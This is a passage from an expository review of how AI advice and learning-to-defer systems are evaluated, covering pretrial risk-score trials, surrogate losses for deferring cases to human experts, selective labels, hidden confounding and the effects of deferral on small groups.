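
The design also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. A judge who sees the score in half of cases might learn which facts raise it and start using them in the rest. If advice made a judge four points more accurate in every case, including those without a score, the trial would show no benefit.

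Ben-Michael and colleagues reply that they used only first arrests, and that earlier tests on the trial's data were consistent with no such influence. Using only first arrests prevents a judge from remembering a defendant's score from a previous arrest, but not from learning from other people's scores.

Even if judges learn from the score, the two halves contain the same mix of defendants, so the formula still measures the benefit of showing the score in one more case to a judge who already knows it well. A court deciding whether to introduce the score would want to know the full effect of introducing it. To measure that, researchers could randomise judges or courts instead of cases, but they would need many more judges or courts.

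### Few judges

The same judge decided cases in both halves of the trial, so the measured effect of advice cannot be due to one half having better judges. However, the margins of error cover only chance differences between cases. They do not show how much the result would vary with different judges, and more cases from the same judge would not reveal that.

The score was stricter than the judges in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges in Utah. In the Utah trial, judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the score, compared with 18.3% when they didn't. A gain or loss for one group in Dane County is therefore poor evidence about the same group elsewhere.

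### Scoring by both outcomes

The most fundamental objection is that the method judges a decision only by what a defendant would do if released. It counts cash bail as correct for any defendant who would offend if released, even one who would also offend after paying bail. The estimate by Danser and colleagues suggests that such cases are common. If about 25% of defendants would commit a new crime when released and bail deters about 5% of all defendants, then roughly four-fifths of the "correct" bail decisions prevent no crime.

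Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their choice has some justification, because the score is designed to predict behaviour on release, and scoring decisions by both outcomes requires stronger assumptions. Imai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, have since developed a method that uses both outcomes. It divides defendants into four classes according to what they would do after release and after a demand for cash bail. The last two columns of the table show the gain from setting bail instead of releasing the person. The first of these uses the original method with equal losses, and the second uses invented losses of 1 for bail and 3 for a crime.

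| Class | If released | If bail is set | Gain, by release outcome only | Gain, by both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No crime | No crime | −1 | −1 |
| Preventable | Crime | No crime | +1 | +2 |
| Hopeless | Crime | Crime | +1 | −1 |
| Backlash | No crime | Crime | −1 | −4 |

The original method cannot distinguish preventable from hopeless cases, or safe cases from those where bail backfires. The alternative can, which also lets it account for regret. When a defendant pays bail and commits no crime, the observed decision and outcome are the same whether the case was safe or preventable, but an evaluator may want to judge bail more harshly in the safe case because it was unnecessary.

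Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so this approach needs two further assumptions. The first is that the value of a decision is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happens and one that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. In the table, this means the gains for safe and hopeless cases must add up to the same total as the gains for preventable and backlash cases, as they do in both columns.

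With this restriction, an evaluator can calculate the average value without knowing how many people belong to each class, but the method doesn't reveal those numbers. Imai and colleagues point out that with two decisions and two outcomes, an ordinary score based only on the decision and what followed can reproduce any score of this kind. In that case, the four classes change how the score is interpreted more than how it is calculated. They add more when judges choose among several options, such as release, low bail, high bail and jail without bail.

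The other assumption, which the original design was meant to avoid, is that the records contain everything that influenced the judge. It is more believable in Utah than in most courts because judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files for the 9,855 cases they studied. The files included police officers' descriptions of the arrests, which the researchers turned into data using a language model. The assumption would be hard to defend in Dane County, where officials hold a hearing.

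## How does a system learn which cases to hand to a person?

The judges in Dane County and Utah decided every case themselves, with or without advice. A system that decides most cases and defers the rest needs a rule for choosing which ones to defer. Fraud detection is a typical use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online shops where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and human analysts have time to review only a small fraction, such as 5%.

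### Deferring when confidence is low

The simplest rule uses only the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any possible answer. The system keeps a case if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers it to a person. Leitão and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

Operators usually set the threshold to reach a target coverage. To have the system decide 90% of cases, they take cases the model didn't train on and find the confidence level that 10% of them fall below. They can also derive the threshold from how bad a deferral is compared with an error. If a deferral is always 0.2 times as bad as an error, the system should defer whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, which means its confidence is below 80%.

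This rule is popular and easy to apply because it needs no data about the person. But it doesn't account for differences in the person's reliability from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

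### One loss for the model and the person

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which means training a predictor and a deferral rule together on the errors of the whole team. For case $i$, let $y_i$ be the correct answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer and $m_i$ the person's. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-d_i)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i \neq y_i) + d_i\,\mathbb{1}(m_i \neq y_i) + c\,d_i\Big]$$

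where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it defers, and adds a charge $c$ for each deferral. If the person's expected loss is the same on every case, the last two terms become a constant cost per deferral, and the loss is the one behind the confidence rule.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on real records of criminal defendants and patients, but with simulated decision-makers. The simulated judge was a second classifier that also knew whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. It was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for the model alone. The extra information reveals the correct answer for some defendants, so the test favored deferral. In a harder version, they reversed 30% of the judge's answers on younger defendants, which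 made the judge less accurate overall than the model. The best combination still outperformed both, and it handed older defendants' cases to the judge more often than younger defendants' cases.

### The best rule

The loss leads directly to a rule for each case. If the system keeps a case with recorded details $x$, it should give the most probable answer. Its chance of an error is then $1 - p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of that answer. If it defers, the expected cost is $1 - q(x) + c$, where $q(x)$ is the chance that the person is right about a case with those details. Deferring is at least as good when $1 - q(x) + c \leq 1 - p(x)$, or

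$$q(x) - p(x) \geq c$$

If there is no penalty for deferring, the system should defer whenever the person's probability of being right, $q(x)$, is at least as high as the model's, $p(x)$. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that $q(x)$ can exceed $p(x)$ even if the model is as good as its data allow, because the person may have information that the model lacks.

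A cap on deferrals works much like a penalty on each deferral. Each deferral adds $q(x) - p(x)$ to the team's expected accuracy, so the system should rank cases by that difference and defer those with the largest difference first, until the person's time runs out or the difference falls to zero. The following example is invented.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Model right | Person right | Gain from deferring |
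|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 10% | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Easier for the person | 10% | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Easy for both | 80% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

The model alone is right 89.5% of the time. If the person can take 10% of the cases, a confidence rule sends the ones that are hard for both the model and the person, which raises accuracy to 89.7%. The comparing rule sends the ones that are easier for the person, which raises accuracy to 91.0%. The comparing rule would make the same choice with a penalty of five points per deferral.

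When a system can defer to several people, it shouldn't always send a case to the person best at handling it. Leitão and colleagues imagine an analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything. A rule that considers one case at a time would send that analyst every deferred case, but the team would do better if the analyst took only the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

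### A minority that both find difficult

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time in the majority group and people are right 85% of the time. In the minority group, which makes up 10% of cases, the model is right 70% of the time and people are right 60% of the time. Assume the model's confidence matches its accuracy and is the same for every case in a group.

| | Majority | Minority | All cases |
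|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| People alone | 85% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Confidence rule, threshold 80% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Comparing rule | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |

The confidence rule defers every minority case to people, who do worse on those cases than the model. The comparing rule defers no cases, because the model is ten percentage points more accurate than people in both groups. Accuracy on the cases the system keeps is 95% under the confidence rule and 92.5% under the comparing rule, so someone who checked only those cases would prefer the confidence rule.

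The comparing rule can also find the part of a group that people handle well. Suppose that people are right in 85% of cases in one half of the minority and 35% in the other, which still averages 60%. If the recorded details distinguish the two halves, the comparing rule hands only the first half to people, and accuracy in the minority rises to 77.5%. The confidence rule can't separate the halves, because the model's confidence is 70% in both.

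This depends on good estimates of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, which are hardest to get for a small group. If a model is right 70% of the time but its confidence is 90%, the system will keep cases that people would decide correctly 80% of the time. Estimates of people's accuracy can be just as poor. If the system estimates it from only 20 minority cases, and people's true accuracy is 60%, there is a 25% chance that they get at least 14 of the 20 right. They would then seem at least as accurate as the model, and the system would hand every minority case to a person.

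### Why training needs a substitute loss

Developers train neural networks by changing their parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. That doesn't work when the loss is a count of errors. A tiny change to a parameter occasionally flips a decision and makes the count jump, but it usually leaves every decision and the count unchanged, so developers can't tell which direction would reduce the loss.

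Madras and colleagues dealt with this by scoring probabilities instead of counting errors and having the network output a probability of deferral. During training, they used a smooth approximation of a random draw from that probability to decide whether to defer or keep each case. Later researchers looked for a *surrogate loss*, a smooth replacement for the original loss that is easy to minimise. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

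Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer in 2020. They treated deferral as one more class. With two possible diagnoses, for example, the network produces three scores that add up to 1: one for each diagnosis and one for deferring. As Mou and colleagues write it, the loss on a case is

$$-\log s_y - \mathbb{1}(m = y)\,\log s_D$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class and $s_D$ is the score for deferral. The first term rewards a high score for the correct class. The second rewards a high score for deferral, but only if the person was right.

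A short calculation shows why this works. Among cases with the same recorded details, let $p_k$ be the probability that class $k$ is correct and $q$ the chance that the person is right. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_k p_k \log s_k - q \log s_D$$

Since the scores must add up to 1, this is smallest when they are proportional to their weights:

$$s_k = \frac{p_k}{1+q}, \qquad s_D = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

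Every score has the same denominator, so deferral scores highest exactly when $q$ is greater than every $p_k$, which is the best rule again. In the minority example, with two possible answers, the scores would be about 0.44 and 0.19 for the answers and 0.38 for deferral, so the system keeps the case.

### Calibration and limited models

The 2020 surrogate gives the right decisions in theory, but its scores can imply impossible probabilities. Solving the last formula for $q$, the chance that the person is right, gives $s_D/(1-s_D)$. If an imperfectly trained network gives deferral a score of 0.6, that chance comes out as 150%. This matters to an operator who wants to subtract a penalty for deferrals or tell a doctor how reliable the referral is.

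Verma and Nalisnick addressed the problem in 2022 with a "one-vs-all" loss. It replaces the shared scores with a separate yes-or-no question for each class, plus one about whether the person would be right. Each question gets its own probability, which can't exceed 100%.

Consistency also assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. A simpler model, such as one that can only separate cases with a straight line, may be able to divide cases between itself and a person without errors, yet fail to learn that division when trained on the 2020 surrogate. One reason is that the surrogate always penalises the model for failing to learn a case, even when the person would get it right. The "realizable" surrogate that Mozannar and colleagues published in 2023 rewards a high score on any correct action, whether that is choosing the right class or deferring to a person who knows the answer.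 *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as state of the art. The paper also tests a simpler method that trains a model of human error alongside the classifier and compares the two confidences.

If the predictor and the deferral rule are trained together with a loss that ignores the model's errors on deferred cases, the model may learn nothing useful about those cases. Leitão and colleagues note that its output is then useless as advice to the analysts who receive them. The system is also fragile, because the model has to decide those cases itself if the analysts are suddenly unavailable. The alternative is to train the predictor on all cases first and then learn only the deferral rule. This gives up some specialisation, but it seems the safer choice wherever staffing varies or people want to see the model's prediction.

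### Several experts, few labels

Recent work mostly tries to make these methods fit real workplaces. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the guarantee behind the realizable surrogate to several experts, treating each as another option with its own penalty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong answer the same penalty whether it comes from an expert or the model. An expert's right answer also carries a penalty, because the expert's time isn't free. With a raw consultation fee of 0.1, the formula implies that the system should defer only if an expert is at least 1.1 times as likely as the model to be right. If the model's probability is 70%, the expert's must be at least 77%.

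Standard methods for deferring to several experts need every expert's answer on every training case. If all ten members of a fraud team had to review each purchase, the team could review only a tenth as many as it could with one reviewer per purchase. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) therefore accounts for the cost of asking experts during training.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to learn about each expert from as few as 20 labelled images. They trained one model on the past decisions of many experts. Given a handful of a person's decisions and the correct answers, the model predicts whether that person would be right about a new image. They used these predictions to fill in the missing expert labels, then trained an ordinary deferral system on the result. That system soon performed almost as well as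 one trained on complete labels.

The experts were simulated, though, and their errors were unusually easy to describe. On the ten-class tasks, each expert was always right about eight kinds of image and always wrong about the other two. A doctor's weaknesses are rarely so clear-cut. Also, if a minority group makes up 10% of cases, a sample of 20 will contain about two cases from that group.

### Experts who change

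People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If a model correctly cleared 78%, healthy patients would be better off with the radiologists in the early morning and with the model in the late morning. The best rule has the same form as before, except that $q$ now depends on the time as well as the case.

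Their system estimates the person's current reliability from recent results. It outperformed standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, although some followed the changing accuracy of real annotators. In use, however, the system receives results on the person's accuracy only for the cases it defers. When it keeps a case, it carries forward the last available result. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered and has to rely on patterns from its training.

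Dang and colleagues deal with this by occasionally choosing at random among the possible answers and the available experts. Under their assumptions, the total extra loss from learning over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Random choices may be acceptable for sorting images, but a hospital could hardly send a patient to the option it believes is worse just to learn from the result. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in which a language model answers some questions and the correct answers to the rest arrive only after an expert has worked through a queue.

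### What selective labels break

Computing the loss requires both the person's decision and the correct answer for each training case. Records from a working system often lack one of them. Fraud analysts review only the purchases the model rated most doubtful, so their decisions on ordinary purchases are missing. Researchers can try to predict the missing decisions, but Leitão and colleagues warn that this fails when the reviewed cases differ from the others, as they do here. For the same reason, a deferral system can't simply retrain on the data it produces.

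With selective labels, some correct answers are also missing, so nobody can score the analyst or the model on a declined purchase. Leaving out such cases can produce a bad deferral rule. In an invented example about bail, a judge sees 100 defendants with identical recorded details and uses what is said in court to decide whom to release.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 50 | 50 |
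| Would offend if released | 5 | 35 |
| Outcome on record? | Yes | No |

The judge is right about 45 of the people released and 35 of those detained, or 80% in total. But the labelled records contain only the 50 who were released. On those records, the judge appears to release everybody and is right 90% of the time, as is a model that predicts no offence for everybody. With even a tiny penalty for deferrals, the system would decide all 100 cases itself and release everyone. Accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%, because the training data left out every case in which the judge's extra knowledge led to detention.

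Leitão and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Gao and colleagues that records a reward for each past action instead of judging whether it was correct. A declined purchase earns nothing, whether or not it was fraudulent, while an accepted one earns revenue or causes a loss. Every past decision then has a known reward, though nobody knows what the opposite decision would have earned.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) shows how to score a deferral rule for medical treatment. When the rule defers, the researchers assume that the doctor would do the same as before, so they use the recorded outcome. When the rule recommends a treatment, they have to estimate the outcome from data on other patients. A rule that deferred every case would need no estimates, and its score would be the average past outcome. All of the uncertainty about missing outcomes therefore comes from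 cases where the rule recommends a treatment.

### When the person knows something unrecorded

Estimating those outcomes from similar patients, like imputation, is safe only if no unrecorded factor affected both the doctor's choice and the result. Statisticians call such factors hidden confounders. They are also a reason to defer to the doctor, who can see that a patient is frail even if nobody records it.

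Three recent methods assume that the hidden influence has a limit, written $\Lambda$. If half of the patients with similar records received a drug, the odds of treatment were 1 to 1. With $\Lambda = 2$, what the doctor saw beyond the records could at most have halved or doubled those odds for any one patient, so the true chance of treatment was between 33% and 67%. With $\Lambda = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. The right value can't be determined from the data, so somebody has to choose it.

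Gao and Yin (2025) start from the same kind of weighting as the correction for rare loan approvals. In the example, each patient's weight would be 2 if the records were complete, but with $\Lambda = 2$ it could range from 1.5 to 3. Their method picks the deferral rule with the best worst-case result across all the weights that $\Lambda$ allows. Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, object that this approach learns only from patients for whom the new rule largely agrees with the doctor's past choice. In their simulation, the method improved on the doctors only when the assumed $\Lambda$ was near the true value.

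Ghoummaid and Shalit instead estimate a range for the average outcome of similar patients under each treatment. An obvious rule is to treat when one range lies entirely above the other and defer when they overlap. But like the confidence rule, this ignores how good the doctor is. They therefore give every option a cost:

- Choosing a treatment costs the best plausible outcome of the other treatment minus the worst plausible outcome of this one.
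- Deferring costs the worst plausible outcome of the treatment that the doctor didn't choose, minus the outcome the patient actually had. (A less cautious version uses the best plausible outcome instead, which makes deferring more expensive.)

A good past outcome lowers the penalty for deferring, so the system can learn where the doctor does well. In a test based on data from premature infants, the researchers simulated an expert who always chose correctly in 59% of cases. The team did best when the system deferred about 60% of cases. The researchers also prove that the option with the lowest penalty for a patient is never worse than the doctor's choice if both ranges contain that patient's own outcomes. This condition is strong because the ranges describe averages, and individual patients' outcomes will often fall outside them.

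Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, criticise the use of single outcomes because they depend partly on luck. In their example, the outcome ranges are 5 to 15 for treatment 0 and 8 to 18 for treatment 1, and higher is better. The doctor chooses treatment 1. If the patient's outcome is 17, the cost of deferral is 5 − 17 = −12, but if it is 9, the cost is 5 − 9 = −4. The system would therefore train on different costs for the same decision. With many similar patients the luck averages out, so the criticism matters most for small groups.

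They replace the costs with a target for training that uses only the ranges. The target probability of deferral is the length of the overlap divided by the total length covered by the two ranges:

$$\frac{15-8}{18-5} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

For the treatments, they compare the midpoints of the ranges, 10 and 13, and scale the difference by the total length, which gives 0.39 for treatment 0 and 0.61 for treatment 1. The deferral probability is separate, so the three numbers needn't add up to 1. The system takes the option with the highest number. If it matched this target exactly, it would give treatment 1, because 0.61 is greater than the deferral probability of 0.54. But under Ghoummaid and Shalit's costs, it would defer regardless of the patient's outcome.

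The new target is more stable, but it no longer reflects how well the doctor does. Suppose that in another group, both ranges extend five points further at each end because the records explain less of the outcome. The overlap is then 17 out of 23, or 0.74, while the figure for treatment 1 falls to about 0.56. The system would now defer even if doctors did badly with that group, which is the same weakness the confidence rule has.

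Li and colleagues report better results than the earlier methods at nearly all assumed values of $\Lambda$ in a simulation adapted from Gao and Yin. According to Ghoummaid and Shalit, the hidden factor in that simulation is whether the treatment would help the patient, and the simulated doctor tends to treat accordingly. Deferring to such a doctor when the model is uncertain will work well, but it could work much worse if the hidden factor were a prejudice.

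Choosing $\Lambda$ is difficult in practice, and Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest adjusting it until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. But $\Lambda$ then depends on the size of the staff, and the ranges may no longer cover the actual confounding.

The methods of Ghoummaid and Shalit and of Li and colleagues also assume that deferred cases will go to the same person whose decisions are in the records, and that this person will keep deciding the same way. A hospital that hires new doctors would need new data. Even the same doctors may decide differently once the system is in use, because they will see a different mix of cases, and Pesenti and colleagues found that people's accuracy depends on that mix.

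## What happens to small groups when a system chooses which cases people see?

A deferral rule can fail a small group in two ways. The system may decide the group's cases itself, with high confidence, and be wrong, or it may send people so many cases of one kind that they judge those cases less well.

### Confident mistakes

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested the confidence rule on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In each dataset, a shortcut gives the right answer for most cases and the wrong answer for a small group. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a model can seem good at finding the fluid on X-rays when it has learned to find drains. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no drain. In an article for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers call these patients the most clinically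 relevant group because nobody has treated them yet.

As the system deferred more cases, its average accuracy on the cases it kept rose in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy (the worst group) gained much less. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the model judged whether someone's hair was blond, accuracy in the worst group, usually blond men, fell as the system deferred more. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images.

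The effect of a confidence threshold on a group depends on how the model's confidence is distributed over its right and wrong answers for that group. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if its answer is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps the confident answers, both right and wrong. If a group has many confident wrong answers, the threshold removes few of its errors.

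"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that for many symmetric distributions of margins, including the normal distribution, the effect of raising the confidence threshold below which a model defers depends on how accurate the model is before it defers any cases. If it is right at least half the time in a group, a higher threshold raises its accuracy on the cases it keeps from that group. Otherwise, a higher threshold lowers that accuracy.

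In the invented example below, three groups have normally distributed margins with the same standard deviation. The system keeps a case if its confidence is above about 88%.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy with no deferrals | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Cases the system keeps | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy on the cases it keeps | 93% | 68% | 32% |
| Confident mistakes, as a share of all the group's cases | 3% | 11% | 23% |
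| Team's accuracy if people are right on 80% of deferred cases | 86% | 76% | 64% |

On the cases the system keeps, the gap between A and B grows from 20 points to 25, and accuracy in C falls. But for the team as a whole, that gap shrinks to 10 points, because people decide more of B's cases and are better at them than the model. Jones and colleagues measured only the cases the system keeps, so their results don't show that deferral makes a whole team less equal. They do show that people have no chance to correct some errors. In group C, nobody reviews the 23% of cases that the model gets confidently wrong.

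The confidence rule worked well when the model was about equally accurate in every group before any cases were deferred. The researchers trained such models with a method that minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. With these models, deferring more cases generally improved accuracy in every group at similar rates. The method needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know in advance which groups matter. The models are old, but the argument depends on how confidence is distributed, not on the type of model.

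### When one class fills the queue

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that people judge 80% of deferred cases correctly, whichever cases those are. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether people's accuracy depends on which cases the system defers.

The first test compared which cases three deferral methods hand to a person. The methods were the confidence rule, a comparison of the model's confidence with an estimate of the person's, and the realizable surrogate. The task was to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and only 3.21% of the training images showed one. With the system set to defer about 10% of all images, the methods deferred 48%, 46% and 38%, respectively, of the images that showed a collapsed lung.

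This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model is less reliable where data are sparse and a doctor may do better on those images. If collapsed lungs are as rare among new images as in training, images showing one would still make up only about 12% to 16% of what the doctor sees.

A class can make up most of the deferred cases if it is rare in training but common in use. The researchers created this situation in three other datasets by removing training examples of one class. In a task that sorts galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", the reduced class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods. Under the method that compares confidences, it rose from 46% to 67%.

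The researchers then tested how such a deferred set affects people. Each of 226 online participants classified 150 galaxies from images that the realizable surrogate had deferred. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a set in which 90%, 50% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth, and gave no feedback on the answers. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the reported averages.

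| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class dominated. For smooth galaxies, the drop from 72% to 62% was far larger than chance would explain, but the rise from 72% to 79% was not statistically significant.

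Overall accuracy was about ten points lower with the lopsided sets, yet the researchers' statistical test showed no overall effect of the mix, probably because it doesn't give the common class extra weight. If both classes count equally, average accuracy is between 72% and 75% in all three conditions, so people didn't become much worse at telling galaxies apart. Overall accuracy was lower because they did worse on the common class, which made up most of their images, though they did somewhat better on the rare one.

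People seem to have expected a more even mix. According to the table, they called 57% of the images smooth when 90% were, and 40% when only 10% were. If they had been as accurate as in the half-and-half condition, they would have called 67% and 27% smooth. Pesenti and colleagues compare them to students who doubt a right answer in a multiple-choice exam because they have already ticked the same letter several times in a row. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect.

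The evidence for that explanation is exploratory. In the lopsided conditions, participants who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong. But long runs will mostly be of the common class, so the switch is usually to the rare class, and that answer is usually wrong. The difference in class frequencies could therefore partly explain the pattern.

Studies of airport security and breast screening have found the opposite problem, in which people miss rare targets. The galaxy participants worked for one short session and never learned the correct answers, but a radiologist who has learned over months that nearly all deferred scans are healthy might start missing the exceptions. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, but they haven't tested whether a warning helps.

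### Outcome classes and demographic groups

"Smooth" and "collapsed lung" are outcome classes, or correct answers to cases, not demographic groups. The study doesn't show that people judge dark-skinned patients worse when most deferred patients have dark skin. A hospital also can't protect patients in an outcome class by treating them differently, because it doesn't know who they are until someone diagnoses them.

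The effect can still extend to a demographic group if its deferred cases contain an unusual mix of outcomes. Suppose that 90% of all deferred patients are ill, and doctors respond as the participants did to the mostly smooth set. They would be right about 62% of ill patients and 86% of healthy ones. If 95% of the older deferred patients are ill but only 50% of the younger ones, doctors would be right about 63% of the older patients and 74% of the younger. If the deferred set were balanced instead, and doctors were as accurate as the participants were on the balanced set, the figures would be 72% and 75%. The imbalance would therefore widen the gap from 3 points to 11, even if no doctor paid attention to age.

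An audit of deferral by age, sex or race should therefore also record how many of each group's deferred cases turned out positive, because deferral rates alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

### When the AI says it is holding back

Knowing that the AI has deferred a case may also change how people decide it. Evaluators often simulate deferral by filling in the deferred cases with answers that people gave without any AI. This assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has deferred a case decides as if there were no AI.

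In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each patient could have any combination of three diagnoses, or none of them, and the clinicians chose treatments. They decided three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. For a random half of the clinicians, the system hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. To make this more realistic, it also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden.

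The results below cover only the conditions for which the prediction was wrong or hidden.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives. Clinicians missed needed treatments as often when they saw no prediction as when they saw a wrong one. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives was. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may well do more harm than an unnecessary one.

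When the AI showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The predictions that the system did show may also have drawn attention away from the conditions whose predictions it hid. Tiredness could explain some of the change too, because the cases without AI always came first and no clinicians went through the later cases without AI.

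If the effect is real, it will most harm the groups for which the AI is least reliable. Suppose a system withholds its prediction for 10% of ill patients in one group and 30% in another. If the rate of missed treatment among those patients rose by 11 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by about 1 point in the first group and 3 points in the second.

The effect of withholding predictions also varied between groups of users. False negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the cause. The rise was about the same for physicians (11 points) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

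Announcing a deferral can also help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 198 people looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The AI had deferred every photograph, but the researchers varied whether people were told this and whether they saw the AI's prediction. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. Each photograph needed only one answer, so the screen showed no other predictions that could mislead them, which may explain why the result differed from the clinicians'.

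The results of these experiments conflict on whether deferral makes people more or less accurate, but in all of them, people's accuracy depended on which cases the system deferred or how it told them about the deferral. The optimal deferral rule therefore relies on an estimate of the person's accuracy that may no longer hold once the rule is in use.

### Can a system defer evenly?

Deferral doesn't always single out particular groups. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a student will get the next maths question right, so that a teaching platform can choose suitable questions. They ran each model 100 times with random parts switched off, and deferred to a teacher the 20% of predictions that varied most between runs. The deferred predictions were wrong about one and a half times as often as the others.

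Across three models, the deferral rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and students who gave no gender. It varied more by age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The researchers think this is because older students get harder questions. A school that wanted to review the same share of predictions in each year would need a separate threshold for each year.

Equal deferral rates don't guarantee equal results. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another, deferring 20% of each group's cases could remove every error from the first group but would leave at least 10% of the second group's cases wrong and unreviewed. In Mitton and colleagues' study, the weakest students had the lowest deferral rate, at 16–17%. Mitton and colleagues count this as fair because the system isn't passing weak students to teachers by default, but they note that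 the models often predict failure on hard questions with high confidence. If some of those predictions are wrong, the students concerned have the same problem as the patients without a chest drain. The study didn't test the system in a classroom, so it can't show whether teachers would have predicted better.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the deferral system. Its method, PecMan, trains a separate classifier for each group, such as men and women. For each new image, a second network selects one or more of these classifiers, a clinician, or both, and a final network merges their answers. Training gives extra weight to difficult cases and to groups whose losses differ most from the average. PecMan needs group labels only in training, unlike an earlier approach by Madras and colleagues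 that required each patient's group when making a decision.

The scores below (higher is better) measure how well each system ranks ill patients above healthy ones, averaged over all levels of coverage, with a penalty if the groups' scores differ.

| Images | Groups compared | Ordinary learning to defer | Best earlier method | PecMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Sex | 90.6 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
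| Mammograms | Age | 82.5 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Sex | 90.3 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Race | 90.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 |

PecMan came first on all four datasets, mainly because it was more accurate overall. It did not consistently make results more equal across groups. The penalty for differences between groups lowered its score by 0.4 points on skin lesions and 0.8 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with about 0.2 on each for LECODU, an earlier method that also combines human and AI answers. On mammograms, PecMan's penalty was slightly smaller than LECODU's, at 3.2 points versus 3.5.

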